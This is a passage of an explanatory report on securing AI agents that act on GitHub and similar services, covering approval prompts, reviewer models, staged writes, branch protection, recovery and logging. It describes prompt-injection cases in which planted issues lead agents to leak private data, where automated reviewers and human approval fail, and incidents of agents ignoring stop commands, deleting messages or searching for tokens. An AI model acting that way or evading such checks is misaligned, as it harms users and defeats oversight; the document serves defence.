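Anyone can apply the one-repository rule without knowing the task, but the more precise systems require someone to describe every tool. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer must specify the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. Meng and colleagues expect websites to publish their own maps, as many already publish instructions for search engines. Websites have some reason to do this, but the extension has nothing to enforce on a site that hasn't published a map.

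*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on policies being correct and complete, and people often make mistakes when writing them by hand. Having a model write the policies saves labour, but if it sees only the user's request, it has the same trouble with vague tasks as CapScope. If it also sees what the agent has read, it can adapt the policy to the task, but an attacker can use that content to influence the policy too.

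In ceLLMate, Meng and colleagues have the model choose from policies that people have already written, which is easier than composing new ones. Leading models chose correctly more than 94% of the time. If a request doesn't name a website, such as "purchase a coffee maker", ceLLMate grants no access. For clearer requests, it asks the user to confirm the chosen policies. Progent also relies on a person to approve wider policies, unless it is set to decide automatically. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who approves the wrong policy can give the agent more authority than the task needs.

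## Asking for approval before a write

A public comment can be harmless or disastrous depending on its content, so permissions set in advance can't determine whether an agent should post it. Many AI products pause the agent and ask the user to approve such writes. How much this helps depends on what the approval prompt shows and whether the user still reads the prompts after seeing dozens of them.

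### Consent, approval and standing approval

Someone who uses an assistant with GitHub may give it permission in three ways. Consent, usually given once, connects the assistant to the account. Approval lets one specific action run. A standing approval, such as "always allow", covers all later actions of the same kind.

An agent's access to an account and its need for approval are controlled separately, and it's easy to change one while meaning to change the other. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the permission settings for connected apps only control when ChatGPT may use access it already has. A worried user who switches to "Always ask" will see more prompts, but ChatGPT stays connected to the account until the user disconnects it. Claude's connectors also separate access from approval. According to Anthropic, each user normally signs in to the service first,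 and the owner of a company account can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked".

Standing approval is the riskiest of the three because the user gives it before seeing the arguments of later calls. If a user reads a comment asking about version numbers and chooses to always allow the comment tool, the agent can later post a customer's phone number without asking again. A standing approval can be narrower. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. On GitHub, one such limit might be comments in a single repository. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash with 16 people.

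For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against letting an application infer standing approval from the user's habits. A user who has approved twenty requests in a row may be tired. The researchers also want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, if a maintainer refuses a comment because it contains private text, the agent shouldn't then put the same text in a pull request.

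### What a valid approval requires

The approval prompt has to show the exact action and its arguments, and sometimes even that isn't enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

The user also needs to know where the result will go and who can see it. A call to one of GitHub's tools includes the repository's name but not whether it is public, so the application has to look that up.

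The prompt should also give the reason for the request, since the user may have typed the instruction an hour ago. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recommend quoting the user's original restriction word for word. They take the tool, file and recipient from a record of the agent's actual calls, because an agent misled by planted text may misdescribe its actions. Attackers can also try to make the approval prompt deceptive.

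The software must run exactly the call it showed on the screen. If the repository or the text changes after the user clicks "Allow", the software should ask again.

Finally, an approval should lapse if the tool changes. The NSA criticised MCP's approval workflows on this point in May 2026, quoting the protocol's documentation, which says "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." Many MCP applications ask for consent and approval, but the agency found that some have no way to codify approvals. Even when an application can codify them, the server can change after the user has approved it. In a demonstration involving WhatsApp, a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it with a harmful one after its second use.

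An application can catch a changed description by comparing it with the one the user approved, but it can't detect new code behind an unchanged description, so this requirement can be only partly enforced from the user's side. New tools are easier to handle. On Anthropic's developer platform, MCP tools require approval by default, so a tool newly added to a server can't run unnoticed.

### Two prompts for the same pull request

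Suppose the maintainer of the gardening app asks an agent to correct a typo in the README. A planted issue leads the agent to add some customers' details from a private repository as well. One application might show this prompt:

```text
SomeAssistant wants to use create_pull_request.

[Allow once]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

Another might show this:

```text
Open a pull request in octocat/garden-planner
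Visibility:  PUBLIC (anyone on the internet can read it)
You asked:   "Correct the typo in the README"
Changes to README.md:
  - Waterring schedule
  + Watering schedule
  + Early customers: <two names and addresses>

[Allow once]   [Deny]
```

| Problem | Tool name only | Repository, visibility and changed text |
|---|---|---|
| The user wanted no pull request at all | Detectable | Detectable |
| The agent chose the wrong repository | Hidden | Detectable |
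| Private details are about to become public | Hidden | Detectable, if the user recognises them as private |
| The change contains malicious code | Hidden | Detectable only by someone who understands the code |
| The pull request will set off an automated job | Hidden | Hidden |

A request to open a pull request contains two branch names, a title and a description, but not the changed text, which the agent pushed in an earlier call. The application has to fetch the comparison from GitHub to build the longer prompt. If the agent pushed to a branch of the public repository, the application should have asked for approval before that push, because the customers' details are already public when the prompt appears and denying the pull request won't remove them.

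Hossain and colleagues studied a similar problem. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

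They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
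| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain, because the interval around that difference includes zero. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two prompts. The volunteers were probably more alert than ordinary users, because every other request they saw was harmful.

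### Who asks the user

The model can ask for approval by writing "Shall I post this?" in the chat, but nothing makes it wait for approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

The AI application is better placed to ask for approval because it receives the tool call before the service does and can hold it until the user approves. It has the exact arguments, but it may lack information about the service, such as whether the repository is public or whether adding a label starts a deployment.

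A browser can hold an action for approval even when the agent clicks through a page instead of making a structured tool call. It can identify the open site, but it may have to infer what a button does from the page.

The service has the most information about a write's consequences. GitHub, for example, has the repository's visibility, its list of subscribers and its workflow files. Under MCP's July 2026 revision, a server can use an `input_required` reply to have the application question the user before a call goes ahead. Model Context Protocol quotes Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, who says this will let its tools ask the user to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. Similarly, the `requestUserInteraction()` function in WebMCP's draft lets a page's tool ask for the user's input while it runs. Chrome for Developers says how to manage consent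 across the parties is still being discussed.

A service that asks for approval through MCP still depends on the application to get the user's answer. The application sends the answer when it repeats the call, and GitHub couldn't tell from it whether a person clicked "Yes" or the software answered by itself. Because the repeated call is a separate request, the server also has to check that the arguments still match the ones the user saw.

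A dishonest website has no reason to ask for the user's approval. Google (2026) therefore advises developers of browser agents to add their own confirmations, and to assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly indicate otherwise. A dishonest site can still avoid that assumption by mislabelling its tools.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Chrome do by default

| Product | Default for writes | Stricter treatment for some actions |
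|---|---|---|
| Connected apps in ChatGPT | "Allow low-risk actions": these run without a prompt | Higher-risk actions may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them |
| Most Claude apps, on Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto mode: an automated check allows or blocks each action | The check blocks actions it considers risky, and Claude looks for another way |
| Claude in Chrome, in its newer side panel | Auto mode | Claude always asks before granting authorizations, and doesn't make purchases or permanent deletions |
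| Gemini in Chrome | The agent works without asking about every step | It tries to get permission before payments, messages and other consequential actions |

The ChatGPT default applies unless the user, the workspace or the app has another setting. OpenAI lists sending a comment and editing a file among the actions that may need extra review, but it doesn't specify which actions count as low-risk. A user therefore can't be sure in advance that ChatGPT will ask before it comments on GitHub. "Always allow" isn't available to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. ChatGPT can start a task by itself when there is activity on a GitHub pull request. If an action in that task needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews the action.

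On 22 October 2026, in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that auto mode would start becoming the default in most Claude apps the following week. Claude Code, its programming agent, had switched in August. The change also affects connectors. Hartherz notes in *Claude*, a set-up guide, that auto mode can run tools marked "Needs approval" without asking. Someone who wants to prevent a write altogether can set the tool to "Blocked".

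Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two alternatives to auto mode. With manual approval, Claude asks before each action. With "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause and no automatic check runs. Some limits apply in every mode. For example, Claude asks before entering potentially sensitive information into a website. The guide's list of these limits doesn't include posting an ordinary GitHub comment.

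Chrome's agent follows fixed rules in a few cases. It asks the user before it visits listed banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password, as Parker described in December 2025. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", since a model may have to recognise that the step is sensitive. The user can also follow the agent's steps in a log and stop it at any time.

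### How well people catch harmful requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A high approval rate is not necessarily a problem, because most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that approved some commands in advance. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

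To measure attention to permission prompts directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task without telling them what the study was about. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

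Anthropic used this result to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they weren't working on their own code. Those are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a universal figure, but the drop during the session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

People did much better in Yan's study of 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions. Only 21% of these participants approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, while 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, which many people would probably find helpful.

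The two studies differ in several ways that could affect attention. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, only had to supervise, and finished in about 11 minutes. More than a third of the requests they saw should have been refused. The testers were busy programming and had one bad request to find.

Browser agents raise a related problem because the user has to watch a moving page. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Hossain and colleagues had each participant do eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They report that supervision helped people avoid manipulative website designs, but also narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

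Telling users to concentrate may not help much. In interviews and observations of everyday AI use with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe paying less attention but might not notice it happening. Inattention also contributes to real accidents. Of 290 incident reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, 105 involved a failure of user review. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

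### Models that review an agent's actions

If people miss most dangerous requests, a second model can do some of the checking. Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, examines each action after the main model plans it and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the main model gets feedback and plans again, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

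The critic receives metadata about the proposed action but not the unfiltered web page, so text planted on the page can't reach it directly. Parker doesn't give error rates for the critic.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, then gives anything flagged a slower check with written reasoning.

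| Test | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Harmful calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check clears most of the harmless calls that were wrongly flagged, but it also misses more harmful ones. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

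Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, reducing its miss rate on attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research from 12% to 7%. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the reviewer, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even without auto mode. The benefit of a reviewer is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's programming tool Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, which OpenAI updated after the test.

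### What a reviewer misses without the content

Hiding content from a reviewer keeps attackers from using that content to influence the reviewer, but it also hides facts the reviewer may need. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel a job with a particular number. If the user never mentioned the number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

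GitHub tasks often depend on the content of issues and files. Suppose the maintainer asks an agent to apply the correction suggested in issue 41. If the reviewer can't see the issue's text, it can check that the agent is editing the right project but not that the edit matches the suggestion. A proposed comment such as "The Hendersons' order ships on Tuesday" may also look harmless if the reviewer doesn't know that the information came from a private file.

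A system can supply some of the missing facts without the text. Anthropic's reviewer now checks whether a push or pull request is going to a public, private or trusted repository, a fact that nobody can alter by planting instructions in an issue.

When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at handling unauthorised actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent more chance to present its actions favourably. The reviewer missed the fewest unauthorised actions when it saw neither this material nor the user's messages, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

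In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, "Clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the branch's history. The user who wrote that instruction could immediately say whether it covered the overwrite, which is a good argument for sending doubtful cases to the user.

### One harmful request in a thousand

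Suppose the maintainer's agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The maintainer will see a harmful request about once every 20 working days, after approving roughly 999 harmless ones.

The table applies the published rates to those 10,000 requests. The rates come from tests with different tasks and different kinds of harm, so only the rough size of each result is meaningful.

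| Who checks | Harmful requests stopped, out of 10 | Harmless requests stopped, out of 9,990 | User's reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who reads the best prompt from Hossain and colleagues' study every time | About 8 | About 1,400 | 92 hours |
| A user who performs like Anthropic's testers | 1 or 2 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Anthropic's two-stage reviewing model | About 8 | About 40 | None |

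Hardly anyone will spend 92 hours reading prompts to stop eight bad requests, especially while also refusing 1,400 good ones. The maintainer would more likely stop reading the prompts, as in the second row.

The reviewing model could instead pass its 48 blocked requests to the maintainer. About one in six of those would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 otherwise, and reading them all would take less than half an hour. The two harmful requests that the model missed would still run without prompting the maintainer.

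### Would fewer prompts work better?

The usual objection to approval prompts is that people click "Allow" by habit, so the prompt mainly shifts the blame to the user. Anthropic's tester study is better evidence for this than the 97% approval rate, because the study included a request that everyone should have refused.

The fall from 17% to 5% during a session suggests that the number of prompts matters. This partly supports defenders of approval, who blame too many bad prompts and argue that people would read a few well-chosen ones. But even testers who had seen few prompts approved the dangerous command about 83% of the time, so showing fewer of the same prompts wouldn't have solved the problem.

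Yan's study gives more reason for doubt. Some participants had a reviewing model that handled the safer actions, and others set their own rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. Both groups saw fewer prompts than the people who approved everything:

| | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% |
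| Reviewing model handles some | 10.0 | 46% |
| User's own rules handle some | 10.9 | 67% |

Fewer prompts didn't lead to more careful decisions. People who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they were asked about. They may have felt that writing the rules had already protected them, though Yan's data can't establish the reason. The sessions were too short to test the effect of weeks of prompts.

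The evidence better supports improving what the prompt shows. In Hossain and colleagues' study, approval of harmful requests fell from 55% to 24% as people got more relevant information. The 39% rejection rate for plans is consistent with this, since a plan is easier to judge than a shell command. However, users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. None of these studies tests informative prompts when harmful requests are as rare as in ordinary work, which is the case that matters most for the reply.

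A person can still catch dangerous commands that an automated check misses, but perhaps not many if the approval prompts stay as they are. In Anthropic's study, the reviewing model allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. On GitHub, a maintainer could follow that advice by letting the agent add routine labels without approval, but requiring approval for merges, workflow edits and anything that makes private text public.

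## What the receiving service can check, hold back and undo

A misled agent's request may come with a valid token and the approval of a user who wasn't paying attention. GitHub can still refuse the request, hold the change until someone reviews it, or help undo it later. None of this requires anyone to spot the planted text. But GitHub can treat an agent differently from its user only if it can tell them apart.

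### Whose name the agent acts under

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably manage all three. Much depends on the identity the agent uses:

| | Acts as the user | Has its own account | Acts under a marked identity for the user |
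|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An agent clicking in the user's session | A GitHub App installed on chosen repositories | A GitHub App that the user has authorised |
| What GitHub can restrict | Only what it restricts for the user | The agent, separately from any user | The agent, to actions that both the app and the user may take |
| What the record shows | The user | The agent, but not who asked it to act | The user, with a sign that an app was involved |
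| How to cut it off | End the session, which also logs the user out of that browser | Suspend the app | Withdraw the user's authorisation for that app |

According to GitHub, commits made by its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, list Copilot as the author and the developer who requested the work as co-author. A digital signature shows that each commit came from the agent and that nobody has altered it since, and the commit message links to a log of the agent's session.

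The choice of identity also affects code review. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If an agent acts as the maintainer, the maintainer can't approve its pull requests, but the agent could approve a colleague's in the maintainer's name. If the agent has its own account, the maintainer can ask it for a change and then approve the pull request, so one person can satisfy a rule meant to require two. GitHub prevents this for its own agent by not letting whoever requested a pull request approve it. With another company's agent, GitHub may not know who made the request.

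### The agent proposes, another program commits

In a staged write, the agent prepares a change and a separate program or person applies it. The agent can therefore do its part without having permission to apply the change.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost demonstration, works this way. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates its general release to 28 October 2026. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages:

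1. The workflow's author declares which writes the agent may propose. A compiler turns the author's description of the job into a GitHub Actions workflow. In strict mode, it rejects a workflow that gives the agent write permissions.
2. When an issue starts the workflow, software cleans the issue's text before the agent reads it. For example, it removes links to sites that aren't on an approved list.
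3. The agent runs in an isolated container with read-only permissions. It can read GitHub through an MCP server, and a firewall limits which websites it can reach.
4. To propose a write, the agent calls a tool that saves the proposal in a file. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
5. After the agent finishes, a second model checks the file for leaked passwords, malicious code and actions outside the workflow's policy. If it reports a threat, the workflow stops before anything is written.
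6. Separate jobs carry out the proposals, each with only the permissions it needs. The job that posts a comment can write to issues but can't push code.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) adds that the agent holds no secrets. A proxy outside its container holds the key for the language model, and a gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers. An agent that searches for a token, as the PocketOS agent did, should therefore find none.

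For the gardening app's issue-sorting agent, the main settings could look like this:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, question]
    max: 1
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

Under the defaults in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent can label and comment on only the issue that started the run. A misled agent could choose the wrong one of two labels for that issue and post one bad comment. These limits, which are narrower than any GitHub token's, would stop it from closing other people's bug reports or adding a "release" label that starts a deployment.

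### Why a permitted comment can still leak

The comment in these settings can still carry private data. The job that posts it checks that the workflow allows a comment, that there is only one, and that it goes to the right issue. Software also removes recognisable secrets, such as access tokens. Neither step catches a paragraph from a private README, because it looks like ordinary text.

The second model might catch this, but it receives only the proposed output, any code changes and the workflow's original instructions. It can't check the repositories to find out where a paragraph came from. In the GitLost case, Levi got private text into a public comment that the workflow had permission to post.

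The agent also needs access to the private text. According to GitHub, a workflow can read other repositories if its author supplies a personal access token that covers them. Rojas reports that the general release added enclaves, which are isolated environments designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Rojas gives no test results for them.

The protections also depend on how the workflow's author configures it. They don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, as InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out. A staged write doesn't necessarily involve a person. A later version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically, although GitHub advertises that the product keeps "human review in the loop". The workflow's author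 can require a reviewer before any write job runs.

### Pull requests and protected branches

A pull request is a staged write that programmers used long before AI agents. But an agent that can push code could skip the pull request and push straight to the main branch, unless the project protects that branch.

A branch protection rule can make GitHub refuse direct pushes and require approvals or successful tests before a merge. GitHub applies the rule whether a change comes from a connector, a script or a click. An approval in the AI application doesn't count, because the review must be recorded on GitHub. But a project can let its administrators bypass the rule, and an agent acting as an administrator may then bypass it too. The agent could also switch the rule off. Agents therefore shouldn't run with an administrator's authority, even on a well-protected repository.

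Agentic Workflows adds checks before a pull request exists. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, a separate job takes the agent's changes as a patch (a file listing the differences), applies them to a new branch and opens the pull request. By default, the pull request is a draft, which nobody can merge until someone marks it as ready, and the agent can't override this. The job also rejects patches that touch protected files, which include workflow files, lists of the outside code a project uses, and instruction files for AI agents. The README is also protected because agents often read it for context, so even correcting a typo there needs an exception. The workflow's author can instead have the job push the branch and open an issue for a person to review.

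The next risk is that GitHub Actions may test the agent's proposed code before anyone reviews it, in a job with access to the project's secrets. The reviewer may not realize that the code has already run. By default, pull requests from Agentic Workflows don't trigger these tests, which is safer but leaves the reviewer without results unless someone sets up a way to start the tests.

Copilot cloud agent has similar restrictions:

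| Stage | GitHub's restriction |
|---|---|
| Starting the agent | Only people with write access can start it, and it never sees comments from anyone else |
| Reading | Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* limits it to the repository where it is creating the pull request |
| Pushing | It can push to only one branch: a new one, or that of an existing pull request where someone has asked for its help |
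| Running tests | By default, someone with write access must first click "Approve and run workflows" |
| Merging | It can't mark its pull request as ready, approve it or merge it |

These limits would have stopped the GitLost leak because the agent couldn't have read the private repository. But a maintainer can still assign the agent an issue that a stranger wrote. GitHub removes hidden text from such issues, but instructions planted in the visible text still reach the agent.

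Administrators can let tests run without someone clicking to approve them. GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* warns that this may allow unreviewed code to gain write access to the repository.

The reviewer may also be a model. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let approvals from Copilot's code review count towards a project's approval requirement, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and GitHub cancels the approval if someone pushes new commits. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in August that Copilot can also automatically review pull requests by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. A project that requires one approval could then have one model write the code and another approve it, leaving the person who merges it as the only human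 check.

### What Git can restore

If a bad change gets through, Git's history makes the code fairly easy to repair. Every commit records the state of the project's files, so a maintainer can restore an earlier version even after several later changes. Most other consequences need a different remedy:

| What the agent did | What people can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code | The earlier version, from Git | The bad version, in the history and in other people's copies |
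| Deleted or overwrote a branch | The commits, if GitHub or someone's computer still has them | The loss of any commits that nobody has |
| Published a password | The file, without the password | The password, in the history and possibly in a stranger's hands |
| Started a deployment | The earlier version of the software | Anything the bad version did to customers or their data |
| Posted a comment | The page, by deleting the comment | Emails that GitHub has already sent |
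| Deleted a database | Whatever the backups contain | Everything newer than the last backup |

The safe response to a published password is to replace it. Removing it from the history takes considerable work and doesn't affect copies outside GitHub.

Issues, comments and labels aren't part of a repository's Git history, so a user who copies the whole repository every night backs up the code but not the discussions.

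### An unwanted push, from discovery to repair

Suppose the gardening app's maintainer wants the agent to correct typos and gives it a token that can push code. The main branch has no protection. At 10:02, a planted issue leads the agent to change the app's download link to a stranger's website, and the push starts a deployment.

1. **Discovery.** At 10:20, a colleague asks why the maintainer changed the link. The commit has the maintainer's name on it, so it had looked routine. If the agent had its own account, the colleague might have questioned the change sooner.
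2. **Stopping the agent.** The maintainer pauses the agent and deletes its token in GitHub's settings. This comes before any repair, because the agent could otherwise push the link again. The maintainer also cancels any automated jobs that are still running. GitHub gives each job its own token, so deleting the agent's token doesn't stop them.
3. **Finding the other changes.** The maintainer checks what else the token did that morning. If the organisation's audit log includes a hash of the token, a search for that hash separates the agent's actions from the maintainer's own.
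4. **Reverting the code.** The maintainer runs `git revert` with the commit's identifier. This creates a new commit that reverses the change and leaves the bad one in the history as evidence. Erasing the bad commit would disrupt colleagues who already have it.
5. **Repairing the effects.** The maintainer deploys the corrected version, warns anyone who may have used the link, and replaces any passwords that the automated jobs could have exposed.
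6. **Preventing a repeat.** The maintainer saves a copy of the planted issue, protects the main branch, and gives the agent a new token that can't push code.

The second step depends on how the agent connects. If it uses a connector, the maintainer should withdraw the application's authorisation on GitHub, because removing the connector from the chat application may leave that authorisation in place. If it clicks through the website, the maintainer has to end the browser session.

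Branch protection would have prevented most of this work, because GitHub would have refused the push at 10:02.

### What the log has to contain

In the third step, the maintainer needs to know what the agent did and why. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal data. It recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, in a sequence that investigators can follow across sessions. Logs should also help detect anomalies, such as repeated requests and authorization failures. If a misled agent keeps trying forbidden tools, these failures might reveal it before it finds a tool that works.

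The NSA's recommendations cover most of the tool call but leave out some of what happened before and after it. The table shows what an investigator would need for the unwanted push:

| Record | Example | In the NSA's recommendations? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Sort the new issues and fix any typos" | No |
| What the agent had read | Issue 57, by a stranger | Partly, through the record of earlier calls |
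| The identities involved | The maintainer, the agent and its token's hash | Yes, though not the hash specifically |
| The tool and its exact parameters | A push to the main branch, with the changed link | Yes |
| Any approval | A standing approval from March | No |
| The request's source | Information from the HTTP headers | Yes, where available |
| The result | A hash of the server's reply | Yes, where feasible |
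| The service's identifier for the change | The commit's identifier | No |

The most important records for linking a conversation to a commit are the user's request and the commit's identifier. Normally, the AI application's company has only the conversation and GitHub has only the commit. Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match them by time and account, which is unreliable if the user was also working in the repository around the same time.

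GitHub connects them for its own products. Copilot's commits link to the session log. Agentic Workflows adds a hidden marker with the workflow's name to every issue, comment and pull request it creates, so a maintainer can search for everything a misled workflow wrote. The marker is ordinary text that anybody could copy into their own issue, so it doesn't prove that the workflow wrote the content.

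A log of exact parameters can include private data that the agent leaked, so the log needs protection too. A hash reveals much less and can confirm that a saved copy of a reply is genuine, but it can't show what the reply contained if nobody kept a copy.

### Who has time to review it all?

If people have to check everything an agent proposes, the agent may save its users time but give their reviewers more work. Liffen and Holleran (2026) observe in *Beyond code generation*, a guide on GitHub's blog, that writing code has become faster but the work around it hasn't. Their observation isn't a measurement of review time, and GitHub sells tools for that other work.

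GitHub's default limits contain the problem less than they appear to. A workflow can open only one pull request per run, but it may run whenever somebody opens an issue. Thirty new issues in a day could produce thirty pull requests, which would take five hours to review at ten minutes each. GitHub also considers the possibility of a misled agent deliberately overwhelming maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests.

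Staging a write doesn't by itself take up a reviewer's time. In the issue-sorting workflow, for example, software checks each label and a separate job applies it. Reviewers' time is a concern for writes that need a person's judgement, mainly code changes. Letting Copilot approve some of these changes would shorten the review queue, but it might miss the same problem as the agent that wrote the code. Copilot approval makes more sense for a file of plant descriptions than for the code that handles customers' orders.

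Agentic Workflows can also close pull requests automatically after a set number of days. The project then goes without any correction that nobody had time to review, but that is usually better than a maintainer merging a backlog of pull requests without reading them.
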